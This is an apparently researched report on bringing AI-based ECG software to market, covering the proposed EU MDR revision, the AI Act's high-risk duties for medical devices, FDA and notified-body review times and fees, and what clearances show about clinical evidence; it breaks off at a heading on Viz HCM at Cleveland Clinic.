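On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and the parallel regulation on laboratory tests. It argues that some requirements are out of proportion to the risks, and that the cost of meeting them leads companies to withdraw devices or delay their launch. About 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized.

The proposal would rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim is to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid unnecessarily high classes. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to drop to a lower class. If it drops to class I, the maker would no longer need a notified body.

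How much software would change class is disputed. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) supports the draft's aim but finds that the draft misses it. According to Bitkom, class I would formally become the default for low-risk software, but other parts of the rule are so broad that most products would still fall into a higher class. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* also considers the effect modest and expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or higher. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) has proposed amendments for what it calls a "more balanced classification".

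Two other changes may matter more to ECG companies. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, according to Gleiss Lutz. A maker claiming that its device is equivalent to a competitor's would no longer need a contract with that competitor. Solicitors Journal doubts that this would help much, because the maker would still have to show full equivalence and sufficient access to the data. The European Patients' Forum wants legislators to delete the easier equivalence rules and keep strong oversight throughout a device's life.

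Supporters of lower classes mainly cite cost. *MDR-Reform*, a statement from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, estimates that the whole reform could save 3.3 billion euros a year. Small companies can't spend the money that goes to certification on better studies, and patients don't benefit from useful products that never reach the market. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks, combined with exemptions from the AI Act, could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in certification, while Pharma Deutschland's members have an interest in avoiding the cost.

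The case for lower classes is strongest for software whose mistakes the user can notice, such as an app where patients record their symptoms. It is much weaker for an algorithm that finds hidden disease, because a doctor cannot see a missed case on the ECG. In class I, the maker would still have to do a clinical evaluation, but nobody outside the company would have to read it before the product went on sale. The FDA's idea of exempting some radiology software from the 510(k) requirement raises the same problem.

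The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that member states broadly welcomed it, but that several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Parliament was then aiming to vote in early 2027, but the headline of Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) later announced a vote for December. Early that month, Parliament's public health committee adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

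The member states' negotiating position would keep certificate renewal mandatory for at least some devices, which disappointed Pharma Deutschland. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text. Until a revision takes effect, the current Rule 11 applies, so a company planning to launch ECG software in 2027 should budget for a notified body.

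## What the EU AI Act adds

The MDR has no rules specific to machine learning, so a notified body assesses a neural network against the same requirements as a rule-based program. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for AI, and most makers of ECG software will have to comply with both laws. For medical devices, the main duties start on August 2, 2028.

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the Artificial Intelligence Board, which both represent the member states, published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the AI Act and the EU's medical device laws apply together. The guidance is not binding, and a 2026 amendment has made its dates obsolete, but its comparison of the duties under each law is still useful.

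### Which ECG software is high-risk

Most of the Act's demands apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. AI in a medical device is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The AI is itself the device, or is a safety component of one.
2. The device needs a notified body's assessment under the MDR.

| Product | Device or safety component? | Notified body? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
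| Standalone algorithm that flags low ejection fraction | Yes, it is the device | Yes, class IIa or IIb | Yes |
| Neural network that decides on shocks inside a defibrillator | Yes, its failure endangers the patient | Yes, class III | Yes |
| AI that only rearranges the menus on an ECG machine | No | Yes, for the machine | No |
| Model that a hospital builds for its own patients under Article 5(5) | Yes | No | No |
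| Class I software | Yes | No | No |

Rule 11 puts nearly all diagnostic software in class IIa or above, so nearly all AI-enabled ECG software meets the second condition. Older programs that only apply criteria written by people probably fall outside the Act, because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output.

The "high-risk" label applies to diagnostic AI that needs a notified body, so a class IIa algorithm gets the same label as a class III heart attack detector. The joint guidance confirms that the label does not raise a product's class under the MDR. But if the planned MDR revision moved a product to class I, that product would lose the label and the high-risk duties.

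Hospital-built models are exempt, even though they can make the same mistakes as commercial ones. The guidance acknowledges this risk and promises further advice on the requirements these models should meet.

### What is new compared with the MDR file

The Act calls the maker the "provider" and an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital, the "deployer". Most of the duties fall on the maker.

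| Duty | What the MDR file already covers | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Reliable, representative clinical data for the evaluation | Quality and bias checks on the training data too |
| Record-keeping | Device identifiers, registration, follow-up after launch | Automatic logs of the software's operation |
| Transparency | Instructions on purpose, performance and limitations | Information that helps a hospital interpret the output, with accuracy in specific groups where appropriate |
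| Human oversight | Usability engineering and user training | Design features that let a person monitor, disregard or stop the AI |
| Accuracy and robustness | Clinical evaluation and software testing | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and protection against attacks on the model or its training data |

**Data governance** is probably the largest addition. Under the MDR, a manufacturer can focus on showing that the finished model works in the intended patients. The AI Act also requires the training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If Tempus sold ECG-Low EF in Europe as a high-risk system, it would need good test results and would also have to justify using a 97% White training set for the patients it intends to serve.

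In the Act, "validation data" means data used to tune a model during development, and "testing data" means the independent data used for the final check. Doctors and the FDA usually call that final check validation, so the Act's terms can be misleading.

To check whether a model works worse in one ethnic group, a maker needs data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. A new Article 4a allows makers to use such data in exceptional cases, if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The maker must protect the data, not share them with others, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

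The AI Act also requires risk management to cover fundamental rights, so a gap like Viz HCM's lower sensitivity in women could raise a question of discrimination as well as safety.

**Record-keeping** under the MDR mostly tracks the device, such as which version went to which hospital. The AI Act requires the software to record events automatically while it runs. For ECG software, a useful log would contain the time, the software version, the score and any rejected recording. An engineer could then see, for example, that the software's flags had doubled after a hospital bought new ECG machines. The log would not reveal missed cases, because it records the software's output and not who had the disease. The maker and the hospital must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short if a missed case of heart muscle disease is discovered years later.

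The Act's transparency rules should help hospitals more than the public. European buyers would have a stronger basis for requesting results for specific patient groups, which makers of class IIb products do not have to publish today. But these results go into the instructions for use, and the Act's public register of high-risk AI does not cover this kind of software.

It is less clear how fully a maker must explain a neural network's output. According to the joint guidance, hospitals must be able to understand the "logic, limitations, and behaviour" of the AI. The maker of a model that detects low ejection fraction from an ECG can describe the model's limitations and measure its behavior, but may be unable to explain which features of one patient's trace produced the score. If notified bodies interpret "logic" strictly, many of these products would have difficulty complying.

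**Human oversight** is already part of how notification software works, because a doctor decides what to do about each flag. The Act also requires the maker to help users stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. Hospitals have to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and report problems to the maker. But more human control is not always safer. According to the guidance, interrupting a highly autonomous surgical system at the wrong moment could endanger the patient. In the EchoNext comparison described earlier, cardiologists who used the software were less accurate than the software alone.

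**Accuracy and robustness** requirements overlap heavily with the clinical evaluation. Like the MDR, the Act sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. It requires makers to test against predefined metrics and thresholds, which makes it harder to choose a favorable threshold after seeing the results. Makers must also state the software's accuracy in the instructions. The Act's security requirements cover attacks that ordinary software does not face, such as adding mislabeled ECGs to the training data. ECG companies cannot use the 2026 amendment's shortcut for products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because that law does not cover medical devices.

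### One assessment for both laws

A maker follows the MDR procedure for its device's class, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment, so the maker does not need a second certification process. It can add the AI elements to its existing quality system and keep a single set of technical documentation.

The MDR's sampling rules still apply to class IIa and IIb devices, including to the AI part of the file. The AI Act therefore requires more in the file but doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company reads it before launch.

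The notified body must also be competent to assess AI. One that already works under the MDR can assess AI devices for now, provided that national authorities have checked that it meets certain requirements, including expertise. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. The Act now lists codes that define what each body may assess. ECG software would normally fall under two of them, the code for medical devices and the code for "AI systems that process signal and audio data". If few bodies obtain both, manufacturers will have fewer to choose from.

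### Changes planned in advance

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the maker did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A planned change is therefore exempt, which gives the EU something close to the American PCCP.

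Suppose Anumana wanted to use its US retraining plan in Europe. It would work as follows:

1. Anumana describes the planned updates in the technical documentation, together with the expected performance and the method for checking each new version.
2. The notified body examines the plan when it assesses the device.
3. Anumana retrains the model and releases a version that passes the agreed checks.
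4. The update does not count as a substantial modification, so no new AI Act assessment is needed.

MDCG 2025-6 advises that such an update should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. Otherwise, the notified body might still have to review the update under the MDR, and the plan would achieve little.

The legal basis is weaker than in the US. The joint guidance cannot amend the MDR, so a notified body could disagree with it. The Act's explicit exemption also refers to systems that "continue to learn" after launch, whereas Anumana's published plan describes separate updates that the company tests before release. The definition of substantial modification seems broad enough to exempt those updates too, but the Commission has not yet explained how the definition applies to medical devices. The EU also has no counterpart to the FDA's detailed advice on writing a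 plan. ECG software does not legally become high-risk until August 2028, so a maker probably cannot rely on the exemption before then.

### The dates now in force

The Act originally applied these duties to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them by a year. Negotiators had expected to agree on the amending law in late April 2026, but a dispute over the Act's list of product laws delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional deal in early May. *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Wery, 2026) lists the removal of double regulation among the deal's main elements.

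Parliament approved the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The Official Journal published it on July 24 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on July 27. The official reasons for the delay are late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
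| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for Commission acts that limit overlapping duties |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for MDR notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. MDCG 2025-6 had counted each unit separately, so later copies of the same product would have had to comply. The new rule gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and, like the MDR's transitional period, a reason to leave the model unchanged. The 2030 deadline for public authorities may limit this exemption, since many European hospitals are publicly run and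 could count as public authorities.

The Commission can limit an AI Act duty only where a product law such as the MDR already protects people at least as well. Risk management and the quality system are good candidates because the laws overlap most there. Limiting the duties to keep automatic logs or check training data would be hard to justify because the MDR has no close equivalents.

### Which law should lead

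Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The MDR is in Section A, so the Act's high-risk duties will apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the MDR and moving it to Section B. Only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and any further AI requirements have to come through the product's own law.

The Omnibus made this move for the machinery law but not for the MDR. The machinery amendment shows how such a transfer can work. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect specified articles of the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028, to avoid a gap.

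Supporters of the move want to end duplication. Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after launch. Under two laws, a company has to show how each document satisfies both and apply two different tests to decide whether an update needs review. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that panelists called for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products. If the MDR were the lead law, medical device specialists could write AI rules that fit clinical practice.

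Opponents fear that patients would lose protection. As EU health ministers met in September 2026, the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. The association's members could lose some AI assessment work, but the Omnibus itself supports its concern. In it, the European Parliament and Council describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", though they also accept that the Act and the machinery law might overlap.

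The case for moving the MDR to Section B was stronger before July 2026. Makers can already combine their documents, and the Commission can now remove overlapping duties, but only once it finds that device law offers equal protection. After the move, most of the Act's duties would no longer apply directly, and patients would depend on the Commission to write equally strong replacements on time.

Hospitals' duties would be the hardest to replace. The MDR mainly regulates companies, while the AI Act requires hospitals to supervise the software, keep logs and report problems. The list of articles that the Commission must carry over for machinery omits the article on deployers, such as hospitals. If legislators copied that list for medical devices, ECG algorithms could keep most of their design requirements, but hospitals could lose their AI Act duty to monitor how well the algorithms work.

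## How long approval takes and what it costs

Companies often wait twice as long for a decision as the FDA spends reviewing their file. For cardiovascular 510(k)s submitted in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the FDA's review took an average of 77 days, but applicants waited an average of 154 days, according to the agency's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The review was on hold for the other 77 days while companies answered the FDA's questions.

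### How the FDA's clock works

The FDA sets its review goals in "FDA days", the calendar days on which it has a submission under review. It aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 FDA days. For De Novo requests, it aims to decide 70% within 150 FDA days in fiscal 2025, 80% in 2026 and 90% in 2027.

A typical 510(k) with a serious gap in its evidence goes through these steps:

1. The company submits the file, and the FDA checks within about 15 days that it is complete. If something is missing, the clock starts only when the company supplies it.
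2. By day 60, the reviewers either tell the company that they found no major problem or send a letter requesting additional information.
3. The letter stops the clock. The company normally has up to 180 days to reply.
4. The clock restarts when the FDA receives a complete reply. If the letter went out on day 60, the agency has 30 FDA days left.

The FDA can therefore meet its 90-day goal on a submission that takes 270 days in total. It settles smaller questions with the company without pausing the 90-day count.

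The FDA and the industry also share a goal for the total time to a 510(k) decision. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives an average of 127 days for fiscal 2023, within the goal of 128, and 139 days for fiscal 2024, 15 days over the goal of 124. The goal for fiscal 2025 is 112 days. According to MedTech Dive, a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032 would reset the goal to 128 days and lower it to 112 by the end of the period.

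### What the averages show

| Type of submission | FDA days | Days on hold | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), all devices, fiscal 2025 | 76 | 66 | 141 |
| 510(k), cardiovascular, fiscal 2025 | 77 | 77 | 154 |
| De Novo, all devices, fiscal 2025 | 132 | 146 | 278 |
| De Novo, cardiovascular, fiscal 2023–2025 | 137 | 115 | 252 |

The last row combines three years because the FDA had decided only 17 such requests. The fiscal 2025 figures will rise slightly as the agency finishes the slowest reviews.

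Individual review times vary widely. A fifth of the cardiovascular 510(k)s took 64 days or less in total, and a fifth took 256 days or more. At least 60% spent 35 days or more on hold, so a company should plan for a hold.

These averages also include unsuccessful applications. The FDA found 13.5% of cardiovascular devices from fiscal 2025 not substantially equivalent (48 of the 356 it decided on), compared with 4.2% of all devices. The cardiovascular figure for fiscal 2023 was 7%. The agency's report does not explain the increase or show how many of the refused devices were ECG software. De Novo requests fail far more often. The FDA granted 66 of the 155 it accepted for review in fiscal 2023 and 2024. It declined 36, and the other 53 ended when the company withdrew or the FDA closed the file.

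The newest figures understate how long clearance takes because they cover only the files decided so far, which are naturally the quicker ones. For cardiovascular 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2026, the average total time was 79 days at the end of June, when the FDA had decided 100 of the 283 files it had accepted. Averages based on the decision date avoid this problem. The investment bank BTIG calculated an average of about 156 days for all 510(k)s cleared in the first half of 2026, a week longer than before, MedTech Dive reported.

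### Five ECG products

| Product | Route | Received | Decided | Total days | Minimum days on hold if the FDA met its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viz HCM | De Novo | January 10, 2023 | August 3, 2023 | 205 | 55 |
| Anumana, low ejection fraction | 510(k) | September 5, 2023 | September 28, 2023 | 23 | 0 |
| Anumana, low ejection fraction update | 510(k) | March 4, 2025 | July 28, 2025 | 146 | 56 |
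| Anumana, pulmonary hypertension | 510(k) | July 29, 2025 | March 28, 2026 | 242 | 152 |
| Tempus ECG-PH | 510(k) | November 24, 2025 | August 21, 2026 | 270 | 180 |

The dates for Anumana's update come from the FDA database. The dates for Tempus ECG-PH come from *FDA 510(k) Cardiovascular Devices*, a private copy of the agency's data. It lists the clearance date and the duration, and subtracting the duration from the clearance date gives the date of receipt. The dates for Anumana's other two products also come from a private copy.

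The FDA does not publish the dates on which it stops and restarts the review clock, but outsiders can sometimes estimate them. The clearance letter for Anumana's update (K250652) has two dates, one in March 2025 that fits the original submission and one in June that is probably when the FDA received the company's reply to a request for information. If the FDA sent that request on day 60, which was May 3, a 56-day pause would put the reply at the end of June, leaving 30 days until the decision on July 28. This timeline fits the goals exactly, but neither the letter nor the database confirms the pause.

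Clearance of Tempus ECG-PH took 270 days, the sum of the FDA's 90-day goal and the 180 days a company has to reply to a request for more information. Tempus may have needed the whole response period, or the FDA may have missed its goal. Tempus filed four months before Anumana's pulmonary hypertension product was cleared, so it could not cite that product as a predicate when it filed. That and the complicated reference standard in Tempus's study may have lengthened the review.

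A product's second review can take longer than its first. The review of Anumana's original low ejection fraction algorithm took 23 days, and the review of the update took 146. The update included a predetermined change control plan, which gave the reviewers more to assess.

### The work before filing

These durations exclude the work a company does before it submits. That work has four main parts, most of which can overlap.

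A company needs **data agreements** with every hospital that supplies test recordings, and notification software needs recordings from at least three hospitals. If the company approaches only three, it must wait for the slowest to sign. Suppose each hospital independently has a 70% chance of signing within four months. The chance that all three sign in time is only 34%, but if the company approaches five hospitals and needs any three, the chance rises to 84%.

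**The study** can cost more than the FDA's fee even when it uses only stored records. The FDA reports that a cardiologist reviewed the chart of each of the 3,196 patients in the Viz HCM study. At an assumed ten minutes per chart, that is about 530 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one doctor. At an assumed $200 an hour, the review would cost about $107,000, nearly four times the current standard fee for a 510(k). A study that uses echocardiogram reports as its reference standard needs less chart review.

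A company needs a quality system in place while it develops the software, because it cannot reliably reconstruct design records and test results afterwards. The FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485 since February 2026, so one system can serve both the US and the EU.

A **pre-submission** is a free way for the company to ask the FDA about its predicate, reference standard and performance goals before it spends money on the study. The agency aims to send written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that is sooner. Its cardiovascular office took 62 days on average in fiscal 2025. Waiting for the feedback before finalizing the study protocol adds about two months, but the company can negotiate with hospitals in the meantime.

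### Waiting times in the EU

The European Commission pays for a regular survey of notified bodies. The latest results, in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), cover all 52 bodies designated under the MDR and include data up to the end of February 2026.

A maker first waits for a contract. In 65% of cases this took less than two months from the application, but in about 5% it took more than six. The time from the signed contract to a new certificate depends on the kind of certificate:

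| Usual time from contract to certificate | Quality system certificate | Quality system and product certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% of notified bodies | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19–24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

ECG software in class IIa or IIb normally needs only the first kind, while class III software needs both. The percentages are shares of notified bodies, not certificates, so a small, slow body counts as much as a large, fast one. The survey covers every kind of medical device and has no separate figure for software.

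Manufacturers cause much of the delay. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, an earlier round of the survey found that 58% of the process time was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. In the latest round, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half the submissions they received were complete.

Notified bodies refused only 989 of almost 32,000 applications, or about 3%. The most common reason, in 30% of refusals, was that the device fell outside the notified body's designation, which a maker can check before applying. Another 25% of refusals were for incomplete applications, and about 16% were because the maker chose the wrong classification or was mistaken about whether the product was a device at all. Only 6% were due to a lack of capacity at the notified body, though a shortage of reviewers could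 lengthen the wait without leading to a refusal.

New rules set maximum times for the notified body's share of the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) allows:

- 30 days to review a complete application and sign the contract;
- 120 days to audit the quality system;
- 90 days to assess the technical documentation, normally in parallel with the audit;
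- 20 days to decide and issue the certificate.

The time limits total 170 days, but the notified body may pause the count while the maker answers questions, up to four times each during the audit and the documentation review. If makers continued to account for 58% of the time and the notified body used all 140 days allowed after the contract, approval would take about 11 months from the contract.

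The same regulation limits how long reviews of changes to certified products can take. A notified body has 30 days to decide whether a planned change needs further assessment, 90 days for that assessment and 20 days to update the certificate. Review could therefore delay the release of a retrained ECG model in Europe by up to 140 days, plus any pauses.

The regulation entered into force on May 25, 2026, according to BSI's *Publication of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977 Revision of Annex VII* (2026). The time limits appear to apply from February 25, 2027, the date given by the consultancy QbD Group.

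### Fees

FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists these charges for October 2026 to September 2027:

| Fee | Standard | Small business |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| 513(g) request, to ask whether a product is a device or which class it is in | $8,596 | $4,298 |
| Annual establishment registration | $13,785 | $13,785 |

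The application fees rose by about 10% from the previous year and the registration fee by 21%. The FDA defines a small business as a company with gross receipts or sales of $100 million or less, and the agency must confirm a company's status before it can pay the lower fee. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* reports that 51% of 510(k) applicants and 81% of De Novo applicants, whose devices are of newer types, qualified as small businesses.

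For a small company with a 510(k), the registration fee is almost twice the application fee. The FDA can waive registration fees for some small businesses in financial hardship, but not for the first registration.

European costs are harder to predict. The MDR requires notified bodies to publish their standard fees, but the total for one product depends on how many hours the audit and documentation review take. The European Commission found that quotations varied so much that makers did not get "a reliable estimation" of the cost. Under the 2026 regulation, a quotation must give separate estimates for the quality system and the technical documentation, and include typical costs for later surveillance and unannounced audits. The notified body must warn the maker if the cost will exceed the estimate by more than 10%. Audits continue every year, so the useful figure for comparing bids is the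 cost over the whole life of the certificate.

### Timeline 1: a 510(k) with a close predicate

Suppose a company has finished a model that flags low ejection fraction and wants to sell it in the US as notification software. It has kept proper development records and needs a retrospective study at three hospitals. Month 0 begins the day the company stops changing the model.

| Step | Months | Basis |
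|---|---|---|
| Pre-submission | 0–3 | Assumed one month to write; FDA average of two months for feedback |
| Hospital agreements and ethics approval | 0–4 | Assumption |
| Software file, security, usability test and quality system | 0–7 | Assumption |
| Data collection, test of the model and analysis | 4–7 | Assumption |
| Final assembly of the submission | 7–8 | Assumption |
| FDA review, including a pause | 8–13 | Cardiovascular average of 154 days |
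| Hospital contract, installation and training | 13–15 | Assumption |

The first patient would benefit after about 15 months. The total would be 12 months or less if the review were among the fastest fifth, and 18 months or more if it were among the slowest fifth. The FDA would actively review the file for only two and a half of the 15 months. Even a 23-day review like Anumana's first would cut the total only to about 11 months.

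The first three steps run in parallel. The study cannot start until the hospitals have signed, and the company should not finalize the protocol before it has the FDA's feedback. The company can prepare the installation during the review but cannot sell the software until it has clearance.

### Timeline 2: a De Novo and a CE mark

If the company made the bolder claim that a negative result from the same model lets a doctor skip the echocardiogram, the model would probably need a De Novo classification in the US. The timeline assumes class IIb in the EU and a prospective study that gives every participant an echocardiogram and satisfies both the US and EU reviewers.

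| Step | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-submission | 0–3 | As in timeline 1 |
| Hospital agreements and ethics approval | 0–6 | Assumption |
| Software file and quality system | 0–20 | Assumption |
| Prospective study | 6–18 | Assumption |
| Analysis and completion of both files | 18–20 | Assumption |
| **US:** De Novo review | 20–28 | Cardiovascular average of 252 days |
| **US:** installation and first use | 28–30 | Assumption |
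| **EU:** application and contract | 20–22 | Under two months in 65% of cases |
| **EU:** audit, review and certificate | 22 to 35–40 | Most common range, 13–18 months |
| **EU:** registration, installation and first use | 35–40 to 37–42 | Assumption |

Clinical use would begin in the US after about two and a half years and in the EU after three to three and a half years. The bolder claim doubles the time to the US market, and most of the extra time is spent on the study. If the notified body put the software in class III, the company would also need a product certificate. If the notified body took 24 months, clinical use in the EU would begin in month 48.

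This timeline assumes that the FDA grants the request, which it did for only 10 of the 17 cardiovascular requests in the table of averages. The European dates may come earlier, because a company that stopped changing its model in December 2026 would apply to a notified body in August 2028, when the new time limits should be in force. If certification then took 11 months from the contract, European use could begin in month 35. But the AI Act's high-risk duties also start in August 2028, so the notified body would have more to check.

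A company can go through the US and EU reviews at the same time because they use much of the same evidence. Waiting for the FDA's decision before applying in Europe would add eight months to the European timeline. Some small companies might still wait, since answering two sets of reviewers at once takes staff, and US sales could help pay for European certification.

### The faults that cost the most time

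A flaw in the study delays approval far longer than a flaw in the paperwork. Suppose the FDA discovers during timeline 1 that one of the three test hospitals also supplied training data. On the assumptions above, the company would need seven months to sign an agreement with a replacement hospital and collect new data, but it has only 180 days to reply. It would probably have to withdraw and resubmit, pay a second fee, and wait for another full review. If the original study had included a fourth hospital, the company could drop the faulty site and repeat the analysis in a few weeks.

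An unsuitable reference standard can be worse, because every patient may need a new label or a new scan. In timeline 2, repeating the prospective study would add at least a year. A pre-submission is the cheapest way to guard against this, provided the company asks specific questions. Asking "Is an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG acceptable?" is more useful than asking for general comments.

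A claim that goes beyond the evidence can also delay approval by months. HeartBeam, for example, waited about ten months for a refusal, which it later overturned on appeal. A company can sometimes avoid such a dispute by submitting a narrower claim first and adding others later, though each addition may need its own 510(k).

Missing documents are usually quicker to fix. The FDA turned back about 10% of cardiovascular 510(k)s at the first completeness check in fiscal 2025, and most of those companies only had to supply what was missing. In the EU, applying to a notified body that is not designated for the product is a more serious administrative mistake, because the maker has to find another one and wait for a new contract.

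## Judging what a clearance proves

A hospital that is deciding whether to rely on cleared ECG software needs to answer three questions:

1. Does the software detect the condition?
2. Does it do so in this hospital's patients and on its ECG machines?
3. Do patients fare better when doctors use it?

The FDA's review concentrates on the first. It covers the second only as far as the test patients resemble the hospital's own, and makers rarely have to address the third. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (2026), a guide for heart rhythm specialists, describes clearance as confirmation that a model can do one defined task under set conditions.

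### What the public summaries contain

Several research teams have tallied the information in the FDA's public summaries for AI devices of all kinds, most of them radiology products.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. The public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%), stated that there was none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for 180 (20%). Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomization, and 12 were randomized. The documents gave no design for the other 259. They gave sensitivity for only 183 of the 505 studies, results by sex for only 145, and results by age for only 117.

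Lin, Jain and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices authorized up to July 2023 for *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Only 31 summaries described the demographics of the study population, and three reported patient outcomes such as survival. The median sample size, among summaries that gave one, was 300. An assessment of demographic bias was reported for 19% of the devices authorized from 2021 on, up from 2.5% before, but results from a safety assessment were reported for 13%, down from 37%.

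*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) also reports a search of trial registers and medical journals, covering devices authorized up to December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, only 34 were linked to a registered trial, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main endpoint was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission. Registered trials were more common for cardiovascular devices (12 of 126) than for radiology devices (3 of 1,059).

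These counts measure only what the public can read. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more, but a buyer cannot weigh unpublished evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues probably undercounted registered trials, because they found them through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages. That search could easily miss a trial that a university ran independently or that began after clearance. The three reviews also draw on the same FDA list, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

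ECG notification software is better documented than most AI devices because its special controls require a clinical test and a label that reports the results. Readers can therefore usually answer the first question from public information.

### What recalls show

A product can stay on the market during a US recall. Often the maker corrects the software or label while hospitals keep using the product. Lin and colleagues list recalls for low battery life and missing precautionary statements, but also one for a product that, after a partial electrical reset, could stop reporting slow heartbeats and pauses.

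In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Of the recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

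That link looks weaker in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Makers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). But products that include hardware were also recalled more often than standalone software (12.1% compared with 2.1%), so Ren and colleagues built a model that accounted for this and other features. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problem, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (range 1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges largely overlap.

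A missing study is therefore a reason to ask questions, but these data do not prove that a study prevents recalls. Makers had recalled only three of the 91 cardiovascular devices, but the lack of a recall does not show that software is accurate, because a maker cannot recall a product for a fault that nobody has noticed.

### When an accuracy study is enough

Makers can reasonably reply to these counts that if a flag only prompts a doctor to order an echocardiogram, the diagnosis depends on the scan, and a false alarm does the patient little harm. Requiring a survival trial for every such product would keep useful software from patients for years. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) as a suitable target for this approach. Doctors often miss the disease,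 imaging can confirm it, and a diagnosis can also lead to testing relatives and assessing the risk of sudden death.

For software of this kind, accuracy evidence can be proportionate to the risk at the time of clearance, but a hospital still has to find out whether patients benefit. That depends on whether doctors act on the flags, whether the scanning department has room, and whether treatment helps people whose disease was found through screening, none of which an accuracy study tests. The case for relying on accuracy evidence also fails for software whose negative result changes care, such as a heart attack detector. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound* (2026) recommends treating authorization as a minimum standard for safety and analytic validity, and auditing performance once a product is in use.

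### Viz HCM at Cleveland Clinic

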